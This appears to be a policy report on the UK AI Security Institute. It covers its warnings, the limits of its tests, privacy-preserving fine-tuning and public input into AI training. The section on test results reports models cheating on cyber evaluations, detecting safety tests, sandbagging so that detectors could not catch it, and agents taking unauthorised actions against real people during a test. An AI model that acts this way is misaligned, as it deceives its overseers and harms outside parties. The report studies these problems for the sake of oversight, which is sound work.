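According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), one of the letter's claims is that there are currently "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. AISI is well placed to judge this, and one reliable method would disprove it.

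The directors also wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They cited company figures: OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its AI research and development. These figures are informative, but the companies chose how to calculate them. Anthropic's estimate uses ratings from its own models, according to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. An evaluator with a right to inspect internal development could check such numbers.

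The most alarming claim was that AI could outpace human oversight, a forecast the directors called highly uncertain. Their caution is honest, but the forecast includes no probability or date, and almost nothing that happens in the next few years could prove it wrong. AISI would help ministers more by adding a rough probability and saying what evidence would change the forecast.

The next day, Burnham read the forecast to MPs and set out his four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI as a force for good. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants an international agreement based on them and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

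The letter clearly affected what Burnham said and how urgently he said it, but it is less likely to have been the source of his policy. He had promised standards for security and transparency two months earlier, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. A cyber-attack that he believed AI had assisted had also just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Any of these might have led to a similar announcement. Government papers showing which principles officials had drafted before the letter arrived would help to separate its effect from that of the other events.

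The letter also shows that the principles are far from being rules. Under the principle of human control, AI should do what people want, but AISI says that nobody knows how to ensure this. If a government made the principle a condition of release today, no frontier model could meet it unless officials accepted weaker evidence. It is much easier now to require developers to report incidents and allow independent checks, because they can do both without first solving a scientific problem.

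### What a test result can hide

An evaluation shows what a model did under particular conditions, which may be much less than it could do. Computing power is one of the most important conditions. AISI found that giving agents more of it raises their measured ability and changes how fast AI seems to be advancing. On its 70 narrow cyber tasks, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the task Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Under the 2.5 million limit, a typical successful run would have been cut off about 3% of the way through, and AISI might have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

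Results can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may, for example, find the answer somewhere instead of solving the problem, so testers have to read the records of its work as well as count its successes.

Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. AISI put an agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide who was running the test. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its staff and reconstructed part of its recent research history. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

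The worst version of this problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. In an experiment published in December 2025, one team at AISI trained some models to sandbag and another team tried ten methods of detecting them. The second team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Further training on a correct example recovered the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

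A model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so a failed test doesn't reliably show that it lacks an ability. Sandbagging can't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful break-ins at Zero Energy. If a future model fails there, a regulator should ask what AISI did to rule out sandbagging before treating the failure as reassuring.

Safety tests can themselves cause harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to its *Incident Report*, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovery and published an account a week later. In October it described improvements to its security and the work that remained.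 AISI was open about what happened, but it investigated its own mistake. If a law required more tests of this kind, somebody outside AISI should have the power to inspect how it and the companies contain them.

Even a sound result soon goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by about 60%. The simulated network also ran software from before September 2026, so later security updates might have blocked some of what the models did.

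AISI's test has also become less informative. De Zoete wrote that AISI had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Both Astra models solved it every time, so the success rate can't show whether the next model is better, although time and cost still can. With open models, anyone can modify the model in a way that invalidates an earlier result. In October AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

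A regulator should therefore set an expiry date for any decision based on a test and list the changes that would require retesting, such as a model update or a large fall in the cost of an attack. For an open model, it should ask AISI to try to undo the safeguards before the developer publishes the weights, because published weights can't be recalled.

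## Tools for fine-tuning models on sensitive data

A medicines regulator may hold many thousands of reports about patients who fell ill after taking a drug. A language model fine-tuned on them could help staff sort new reports and notice patterns. But the companies that own the strongest models won't share the weights, and the regulator can't simply send them patients' records. A security agency that wants to test a model with secret questions about weapons has much the same problem. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had such work in mind when it suggested that AISI might build secure methods for fine-tuning models on sensitive data.

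A good method has to protect the agency's data from the developer, the developer's model from the agency, and the people described in the data from anyone who later uses the model. These people remain at risk even if both organisations behave properly, because language models memorise some of their training text and a user may be able to extract a patient's details months later.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that existing arrangements protect developers better than evaluators. An evaluator who sends secret questions through a company's API reveals them to the company. If the questions then enter training data, the model's score on them means little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that examined 31 models and found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about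 half of them. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the company to honour them and to avoid accidents.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation reveals. Let *D* be a set of records, and let *D*′ be the same set except for one record. A training method *T*, which involves some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set *S* of models that it might produce,

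Pr[*T*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*T*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one patient's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Researchers often set δ at 1 in 100,000. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy and is easier to interpret.

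Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record is in the data, so the odds are 1 to 1. Under pure differential privacy, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. If ε is 1, they rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73%. If ε is 8, they rise to at most 2,981 to 1, or about 99.97%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most about 2.7% if ε is 1 and about 97% if ε is 8.

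A differential privacy guarantee with ε at 8 could in principle let an attacker become nearly certain whether a person's record was in the training data. That limit assumes an attacker with unlimited skill who may know every other record, and real attackers are usually much less successful. But an agency that tells patients their data is "differentially private" without giving ε has told them very little about how well it is protected.

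A differential privacy guarantee also needs a definition of what counts as one record. If Anna appears in eight reports and the method protects each report with ε = 1, the guarantee for Anna as a person is weaker, at ε = 8.

### How private training works

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, describe the standard method, which modifies ordinary training. In ordinary training, a computer takes a small batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the batch. Private training goes as follows:

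1. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch, so that each example's influence is visible.
2. Clip every gradient to a maximum length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Gradients shorter than the limit stay as they are.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the number of examples.
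4. Adjust the model using the noisy result.
5. Record how much of the privacy budget this step used, and stop when the budget runs out.

Clipping ensures that an unusual patient can't pull the model much further than anyone else, and the noise hides whatever pull remains.

The record-keeping matters because training uses the same data many times. Sha and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, with batches of 64 drawn from 1,024 records, so each record came up about 62 times on average. Under the simplest rule, the budgets for each step are added together, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 each would total 10. More careful accounting gives a lower total for the same noise. The budget also has to cover every stage of training that uses the data. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) trained a medical chatbot based on an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages, and counted all three toward the total. Once training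 is over, people can use the model as often as they like without adding to that total.

Noise is a particular problem for language models because they have so many parameters. Every parameter being trained receives some noise, so the total damage grows with their number. Developers can limit the damage by training only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, or only a few of the model's layers. Sha and colleagues chose layers by testing which ones still learned well under the worst noise of the expected size. With ε at 5, this modestly raised the average accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model on four language tasks, from 65.0% to 67.3%.

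### How much accuracy private training costs

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) reports the most relevant test for a health regulator. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes, using 44,778 notes. The F1 score reaches 1 only if a model finds every correct code and assigns no wrong ones. Without privacy protection, the model scored 0.52. With ε at 6, ordinary private training scored 0.30 and the best method scored 0.33. With ε at 2, the best score was 0.26.

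At a privacy budget (ε) of 6, the best of the three methods was also the slowest. Dufour and Duncan privately trained two larger models and used those models' output to train the small one, which took 38 to 49 hours, compared with three hours for training without privacy. The worst method at that budget was training a model on artificial notes written by a privately trained model. This is disappointing because an agency could share artificial notes far more freely than real ones.

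Private training can also limit what a model learns in a way that is harder to notice than a lower score. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for it to know, then asked it to write articles on those topics. An automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with ε at 8, compared with 32.9% for the original model without fine-tuning. Private training therefore added no measurable factual accuracy on those topics, even though the model's training error fell steadily.

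Human graders found the same tendency at ε of 16. In the better articles, the share of claims that the source supported fell from 54% to 32%. The privately trained models often scored better on perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, but made more factual errors. An agency that checked only perplexity could end up with a model that produces plausible medical text with invented details.

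This problem is partly built into differential privacy. A model that could reliably repeat a fact found in only one patient's record would reveal that record. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. A medicines regulator might therefore use private training to teach a model how doctors describe a common side effect, but it shouldn't expect the model to reproduce one patient's unusual reaction. For rare cases, it would be better to let authorised staff search the original reports.

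Some results are more encouraging. *When FinTech Meets Privacy* (2025) reports that private fine-tuning performed almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning on four financial datasets. In Sha and colleagues' tests with a stronger model, tightening ε from 10 to 1 lowered average accuracy by only about two percentage points. Their tasks were to choose among a few labels, such as whether a review was positive, which probably requires less detail from the training data than writing an article or assigning 50 diagnosis codes.

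These experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters, and some were years old. Larger models tend to lose less accuracy at the same privacy budget, so the loss could be smaller for a current open model. An agency should measure the loss on its own task before assuming that private training is harmless or useless.

### How well the protection holds against attacks

Researchers test privacy with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a record was in the training data. The usual score is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

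Dufour and Duncan's attacks scored about 0.5 against all their private models. Their attack on the model trained without privacy scored only 0.57, so the test wasn't demanding. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger attack on a 1-billion-parameter model. It scored close to 1 when the model was trained without privacy. With ε at 8, it averaged 0.73 for data unlike the model's original training data and 0.78 for data that resembled it. A weaker attack on the same models scored little better than guessing, so a careless tester could easily declare a model safe by mistake.

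The exact figures need some caution. With ε at 0.1, Marek and colleagues report average scores of 0.61 and 0.64, but differential privacy should keep the score below about 0.55 if the training records are chosen at random. They report the best result from several attack settings, which raises the scores, and the records used for training may also have differed in some way from those left out. The difference in scores between training without differential privacy and training with ε at 8 is too large for these problems to explain.

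Private fine-tuning also protects only the data used for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025), which introduces a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained privately from the start, warns that calling a model "private" after private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security. If Anna had also described her illness on a public forum, the original model might already have memorised her post.

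### Enclaves, federated training and encrypted computation

Differential privacy doesn't hide the records from whoever runs the training. To keep the data from the developer, the regulator can download an open model and train it on its own computers. Sha and colleagues note that organisations with sensitive data often do this, even though open models tend to be less capable. To fine-tune a closed model, the regulator needs a way to train it without the developer seeing the data or the regulator seeing the model's weights.

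A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain how two organisations, such as a developer and an agency, can share one. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of all the software running inside the enclave. Each organisation compares that fingerprint with the software it agreed to. If they match, the developer sends in its model and the agency sends in its data, both encrypted. The enclave runs the approved program, releases only the agreed result, and shuts down.

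The computing cost of an enclave depends on the hardware. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% extra for its recent graphics chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on older-style enclaves without graphics chips, where tests cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor. The prototype would also publish signed results so that users could check that they were getting the model the auditors had tested, which would help address the worry that a company might change the model before release.

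Enclaves can still fail through ordinary mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious, in an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint, so an insider at Meta could have used those settings to run malicious code without changing the fingerprint.

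In federated training, data holders such as hospitals each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the changes to its weights, which a central server averages. The records stay in the hospitals, but every hospital gets the model, so this doesn't suit a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. The changes can also reveal something about the patients unless the hospitals add noise to the changes or encrypt them.

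Encrypted computation protects both sides without relying on a special chip. In one version, each organisation splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and gives them to different computers. For example, 7 might become 12, −9 and 4. No single piece reveals the 7, but the computers can add and multiply using the pieces, then combine the results. The computers have to exchange a lot of data to multiply, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every word, so the method is much too slow for routine work with the largest models.

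| Method | Hides data from the developer | Hides the model from the agency | Protects people from later users | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | No | No | Yes, to a degree set by ε | Accuracy and training time |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | No | Trust in the hardware, and time to review code |
| Federated training | Mostly | No | No | Coordination, and a copy of the model at every site |
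| Encrypted computation | Yes | Yes | No | Very slow for large models |

To fine-tune a closed model on patients' records, an agency would therefore need to run private training inside an enclave and agree with the developer on what happens to the resulting model. The agency can't remove the fine-tuned weights from the enclave, because they contain the developer's model, and it may not want the developer to have them, because they contain traces of the data. The simplest solution is to leave the model in the enclave and let approved staff query it there. If only a few people with security clearance can use it, the agency might reasonably accept a higher ε to gain accuracy.

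### Two pilots with government evaluators

AISI took part in an early trial of enclaves in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2 (a public model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of their real secrets. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of both, and each side reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including just over one minute to move the files and run the test.

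The trial showed that a government and a company could agree on a procedure when neither had anything to lose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) overstates this result by presenting it as proof that the two can share control over evaluations of frontier models.

The next trial used model weights and test prompts that were actually secret. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models, inside an enclave. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government evaluation body, used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, an independent research institute, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons,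 cyber-attacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself. Google couldn't see the prompts or answers, and the testers couldn't see the weights.

The enclave gave the testers only limited protection. Its guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not conspiring against users, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. Google's services also checked and signed the proof of what was running. The testers couldn't inspect all of the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, but a security agency with secret questions about biological weapons probably shouldn't accept it.

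The pilot also used a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. Spreading a model over a cluster creates new ways to leak information, such as through the timing of messages between chips. The partners found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, and more powerful chips won't reduce that work.

Both pilots tested a model without fine-tuning it. There is no public record of a government evaluator fine-tuning a company's closed model on sensitive data in an enclave. Testing is also much easier to make private than fine-tuning. Suppose an agency tests a model on 1,000 patients' records and publishes only the percentage the model gets right. One patient can change that figure by at most 0.1 percentage points, so adding random noise of about that size is enough for an ε of 1 and barely changes the score. If the agency published 20 such scores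 from the same records, the privacy budgets would add up to an ε of 20, so it would need to add more noise or publish fewer scores. Regulators that want to use sensitive data should therefore start with tests and fine-tune only when a test shows that existing models aren't good enough.

### Who should build and run these tools

Any arrangement involving a closed model requires some work from its developer. Marek and colleagues point out that the leading companies' APIs don't offer private fine-tuning, and no outsider could have made Gemini run in an enclave without Google's engineers. But a developer shouldn't supply the only proof that its staff can't see the data.

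The regulator that holds the data should choose ε and decide what counts as one record, because it is accountable to the people in the records. Specialists can tell it how much privacy loss an ε of 8 allows and how much accuracy would be lost at an ε of 1. How much of patients' privacy to give up for a better model is a question of values, much like how much risk to accept from a dangerous model. However, few regulators could build the software themselves.

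An evaluation body such as AISI seems best placed to maintain the tools and run them for several regulators. It needs enclaves for its own secret tests anyway, and its specialists could attack a fine-tuned model before a hospital uses it. AISI wouldn't have to see any patient's record, since the regulator could send the data straight into the enclave. Developers could still refuse to take part, but a law that gave AISI access to models could count loading a model into an approved enclave as giving access. This might also make companies less resistant to the law.

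So far, governments have mostly relied on an outside organisation, OpenMined. AISI's predecessor partnered with it before AISI opened, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement in March. Anyone can inspect OpenMined's software for free, which suits a tool that both sides have to trust. OpenMined's early funders included Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, although the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has supported the enclave work for several years. A government that plans to put patients' records or weapons secrets into such a system should pay for its own audit of the code, and have someone other than the developer host the enclave and check its fingerprint.

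## Tools for bringing public input into model training and risk assessment

A regulator deciding how much patient privacy to give up for a better model may want to know what patients think. Public views may also be useful for other choices that tests can't settle, such as how much risk to accept from a dangerous model or whether a chatbot should share political opinions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that AISI might build platforms for public input, which could help with both of these choices.

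Values also affect what gets tested. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that what experts present as objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. That is clearly true of the choice of what to test. A laboratory that tests only for cyber-attacks will report only on cyber-attacks, however careful it is. But whether a model can break into a particular network is a question of fact that a survey can't answer.

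### How a Polis survey works

Polis is open-source software for finding statements that people with different views agree on. Taiwan used it when it was working out a national policy on ride-sharing. Participants write short statements about a topic and vote on each other's, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, describe what the software does with the votes:

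1. It puts them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into a few groups.
4. It ranks the statements by how well each one does across all the groups.

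The ranking uses a cross-group score. If *V* people in a group voted on a statement and *A* of them agreed with it, the software estimates the group's level of agreement as (1 + *A*) / (2 + *V*). It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and stop a few early votes from counting too much. For example, three agreements out of three votes give 0.8 instead of 1.

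Suppose there is a group of 100 people and a group of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 50 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 35 | 105 | 71/102 × 36/52 ≈ 0.48 |
| Second | 98 | 12 | 110 | 99/102 × 13/52 ≈ 0.24 |

The second statement would win a simple vote, but the first scores twice as high because it has solid support in both groups. The score is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", and even a small group can keep a statement's score low by voting together against it.

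### The score depends on how the software draws the groups

If 70% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. Scores from different surveys therefore can't be compared unless the surveys have the same number of groups.

The choice of formula also affects how statements rank. Blair and colleagues give the example of a statement that 60 out of 100 people support, where the 100 are split into groups of 70 and 30. If 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one support it, multiplying the two approval rates gives 0.36. If 30 people in each group support it, the result rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, uses the lowest approval rate in any group. That gives 0.60 for the first case and 0.43 for the second, which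 reverses the order. Someone has to decide how much weight a small group should get, because the answer can't be derived mathematically.

Blair and colleagues mainly criticize Polis for relying on a single division of participants into groups. They applied the Polis score to data from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election, who had marked every candidate they approved of. Of these voters, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist whose supporters came from across the political range. But the score ranked him 11th out of 12 because of where the software happened to divide the voters.

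The researchers also hid some votes to see whether the rankings would hold up. The Polis ranking became noticeably worse once more than half the votes were missing. When they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people and kept only a small share of votes, the ranking tended to run opposite to the true one. In the real Polis surveys they looked at, the median share of votes present was 15.5%.

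Their alternative uses many divisions. For every other statement in the survey, they split the participants into those who agree with it and those who don't, and check whether the scored statement does well in both groups. They then average the results. Missing votes affected this method much less. They were testing their own method, but the weakness they found in using a single division is real, and a public body using Polis should at least recalculate its ranking with several groupings before acting on it.

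### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic's existing training method, Constitutional AI, taught a model to follow a list of principles, or constitution, that Anthropic's staff had written. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced that list with one from the public.

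Researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, and showed them 21 starter statements. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant, leaving 275 statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups.

The researchers then turned the statements into training rules:

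1. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it.
2. They merged statements that said much the same thing.
3. They reworded each one as an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
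4. For each prompt in a large collection, a grading model picked whichever of two answers fitted a principle better, and the researchers used these choices to train the new model.

The researchers also trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

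The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. The publicly trained model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test for stereotypes. It also answered some questions more directly. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Human raters found the two models equally helpful. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a barely statistically significant gap of 22 rating points, apparently in favour of Anthropic's constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier Anthropic post about the same project, reports no significant difference. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a 22-point gap means that one model would win about 53% of comparisons. With only one model of each kind, small differences could also be accidents of training.

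A more serious weakness is that Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow any particular principle. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. The project did show that public input can change a model without making it less capable.

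Participants cast at most about 14% of the possible votes on the 275 statements, a rate at which Blair and colleagues found Polis rankings unreliable. The missing votes may have had little effect on the rankings, because people agreed about most of the statements. The researchers published the data, so others can check this.

### Questions that divide people

Two of the statements left out of the public constitution were that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both, and the score is designed to exclude statements that divide them. That makes sense for choosing how a chatbot should talk to people. It is much less helpful for deciding how much risk to accept, where disagreement is likely and the government has to choose anyway.

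In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public about risk directly, having 1,000 Americans rank ways to finish a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of in "making AI safe for the public". The project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the results were meant to inform model evaluations and release criteria. They probably couldn't have done so in much detail, because a general wish for good governance isn't specific enough for a tester to choose an experiment or a regulator to set a threshold.

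A narrower question would be more useful, such as how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. If a panel of citizens answered that it is nine times worse, a regulator that accepted their view would act once the probability of danger passed 10%. People would need time and good explanations to answer this question, which a quick vote on short statements doesn't provide.

### What developers have tried since

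OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

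The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec agrees with people, because OpenAI had previously trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain the model's agreement with them. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the survey suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant.

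Public input hasn't become routine at Anthropic or OpenAI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, political theorist Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from outside experts and Claude but not the public. Landemore also advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to try out ways of gathering public input, and says it never grew to anything near the scale OpenAI could support.

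### AI mediators

Developers can now question far more people than any survey company could. According to Landemore, Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, within a week. Landemore wants companies to use this reach for a global consultation on what AI should and shouldn't do. The first draft of a global constitution for AI could be ready within months. Slower discussions between people, ending in a global citizens' assembly, would then correct or replace it.

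The difficulty is that a language model would have to summarise so many answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. Such a model could skew the summary towards its own values without anyone noticing.

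The Habermas Machine, a research system, addresses part of this problem. According to Blair and colleagues, it uses language models to write statements that a group might share, and participants vote to choose between them. Voting should screen out a summary that most people dislike, but it won't reveal a view that the system left out of every draft, especially if few people hold it. The organisers should therefore also publish the original comments and let participants report what is missing.

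### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, a small, randomly selected group of people hears from experts and discusses a question at length before making recommendations. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents of Snohomish County in Washington State spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

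That subject has little to do with frontier risk, but the county could at least act on the answers. International proposals are more ambitious and less developed. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

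Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global assembly to help set the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that companies and governments would all gain from slowing down together, but each fears the others will cheat. Independent evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises. But if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to trust the result.

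They are right about the evaluators. An assembly could supply thresholds that no company had written, but it could not make China or the United States accept them. A government that suspects cheating will mostly want better inspections.

The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a more modest role for assemblies, in which they decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and review afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to working out why a model escaped from a test environment, because that takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. An assembly could, however, agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. This is close to the usual division between risk assessment and risk management, with citizens helping with management.

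### Who takes part, and who writes the questions

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had been confused and gone off topic. This is understandable, but a model also affects people who have never heard of it. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English.

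Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, considers several possible publics and finds problems with each. Data from users show what people do with AI, but leave out everyone who avoids it. Paid studies let researchers ask precise questions, but they typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and nobody knows how this affects who signs up. The choice of public can reverse the result. In polling Dai reports, experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A consultation run through chatbots, as Landemore proposes, would mostly collect the views of people who like chatbots.

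Random selection helps, but an assembly of 40 is too small to measure public opinion. If half the population holds a view, a random panel could easily include from 14 to 26 people who hold it. Ordinary polls are better for measuring how common a view is, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only broad indications of how people judge different proposals. A government could sensibly use a large poll to find out how many people hold a view and an assembly to find out what people think after hearing the arguments.

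*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule. The cross-group score is meant to prevent this, but only protects groups that the software finds. If 5% of participants strongly oppose a statement and are spread evenly across two groups, the statement still scores about 0.90 when everyone else supports it. Those running a survey about disability or policing should therefore check the results separately for the people most affected, whether or not they vote as a bloc.

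The organisers also influence the outcome through the questions they ask. OpenAI chose the prompts its participants saw, and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. Its participants judged each kind of behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI did the same, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Almost anyone will agree that AI should be both helpful and safe, but that agreement is little help to someone who has to choose between them.

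### Who has to act on the answers

None of these exercises required a developer to follow the public's input. OpenAI promised to consider and respond to the 2023 risk ranking, and its staff decided which suggestions from the 2025 survey to accept. Landemore compares the global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades, a long time in AI.

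Making the panel's recommendations binding would usually be wrong, because forty randomly chosen people have no more right than AISI to set the law for everyone, and voters can't remove them. But a government could promise to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects, much as American aviation officials must reply to accident investigators.

If AISI ran such an exercise itself, it could easily become involved in decisions that ministers meant to leave to others. It might write the opening statements, moderate the rest, choose the formula and the cut-off, and then announce how much risk the British public would accept. Ministers would then find it hard to choose a different level, so AISI would in effect have set the threshold. Companies that disliked its next test result could also accuse it of campaigning.

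AISI's testers already make value judgements when they decide how to count doubtful runs. If AISI were kept away from public views altogether, they would have to rely on their own instincts, and it would be better to use a considered public view about which mistakes are worse. A parliamentary committee or a future regulator could put that question to the public, and hire an independent organisation to recruit participants and moderate the discussion. AISI would explain what the tests can and can't show, and check that the briefing material is accurate.

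If a developer says its model follows principles chosen by the public, somebody should test whether it follows each one, including when two of them conflict. AISI could also run these tests, which were missing from Collective Constitutional AI, without having any say in what the principles are.

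## Tools for finding bias in training data and model outputs

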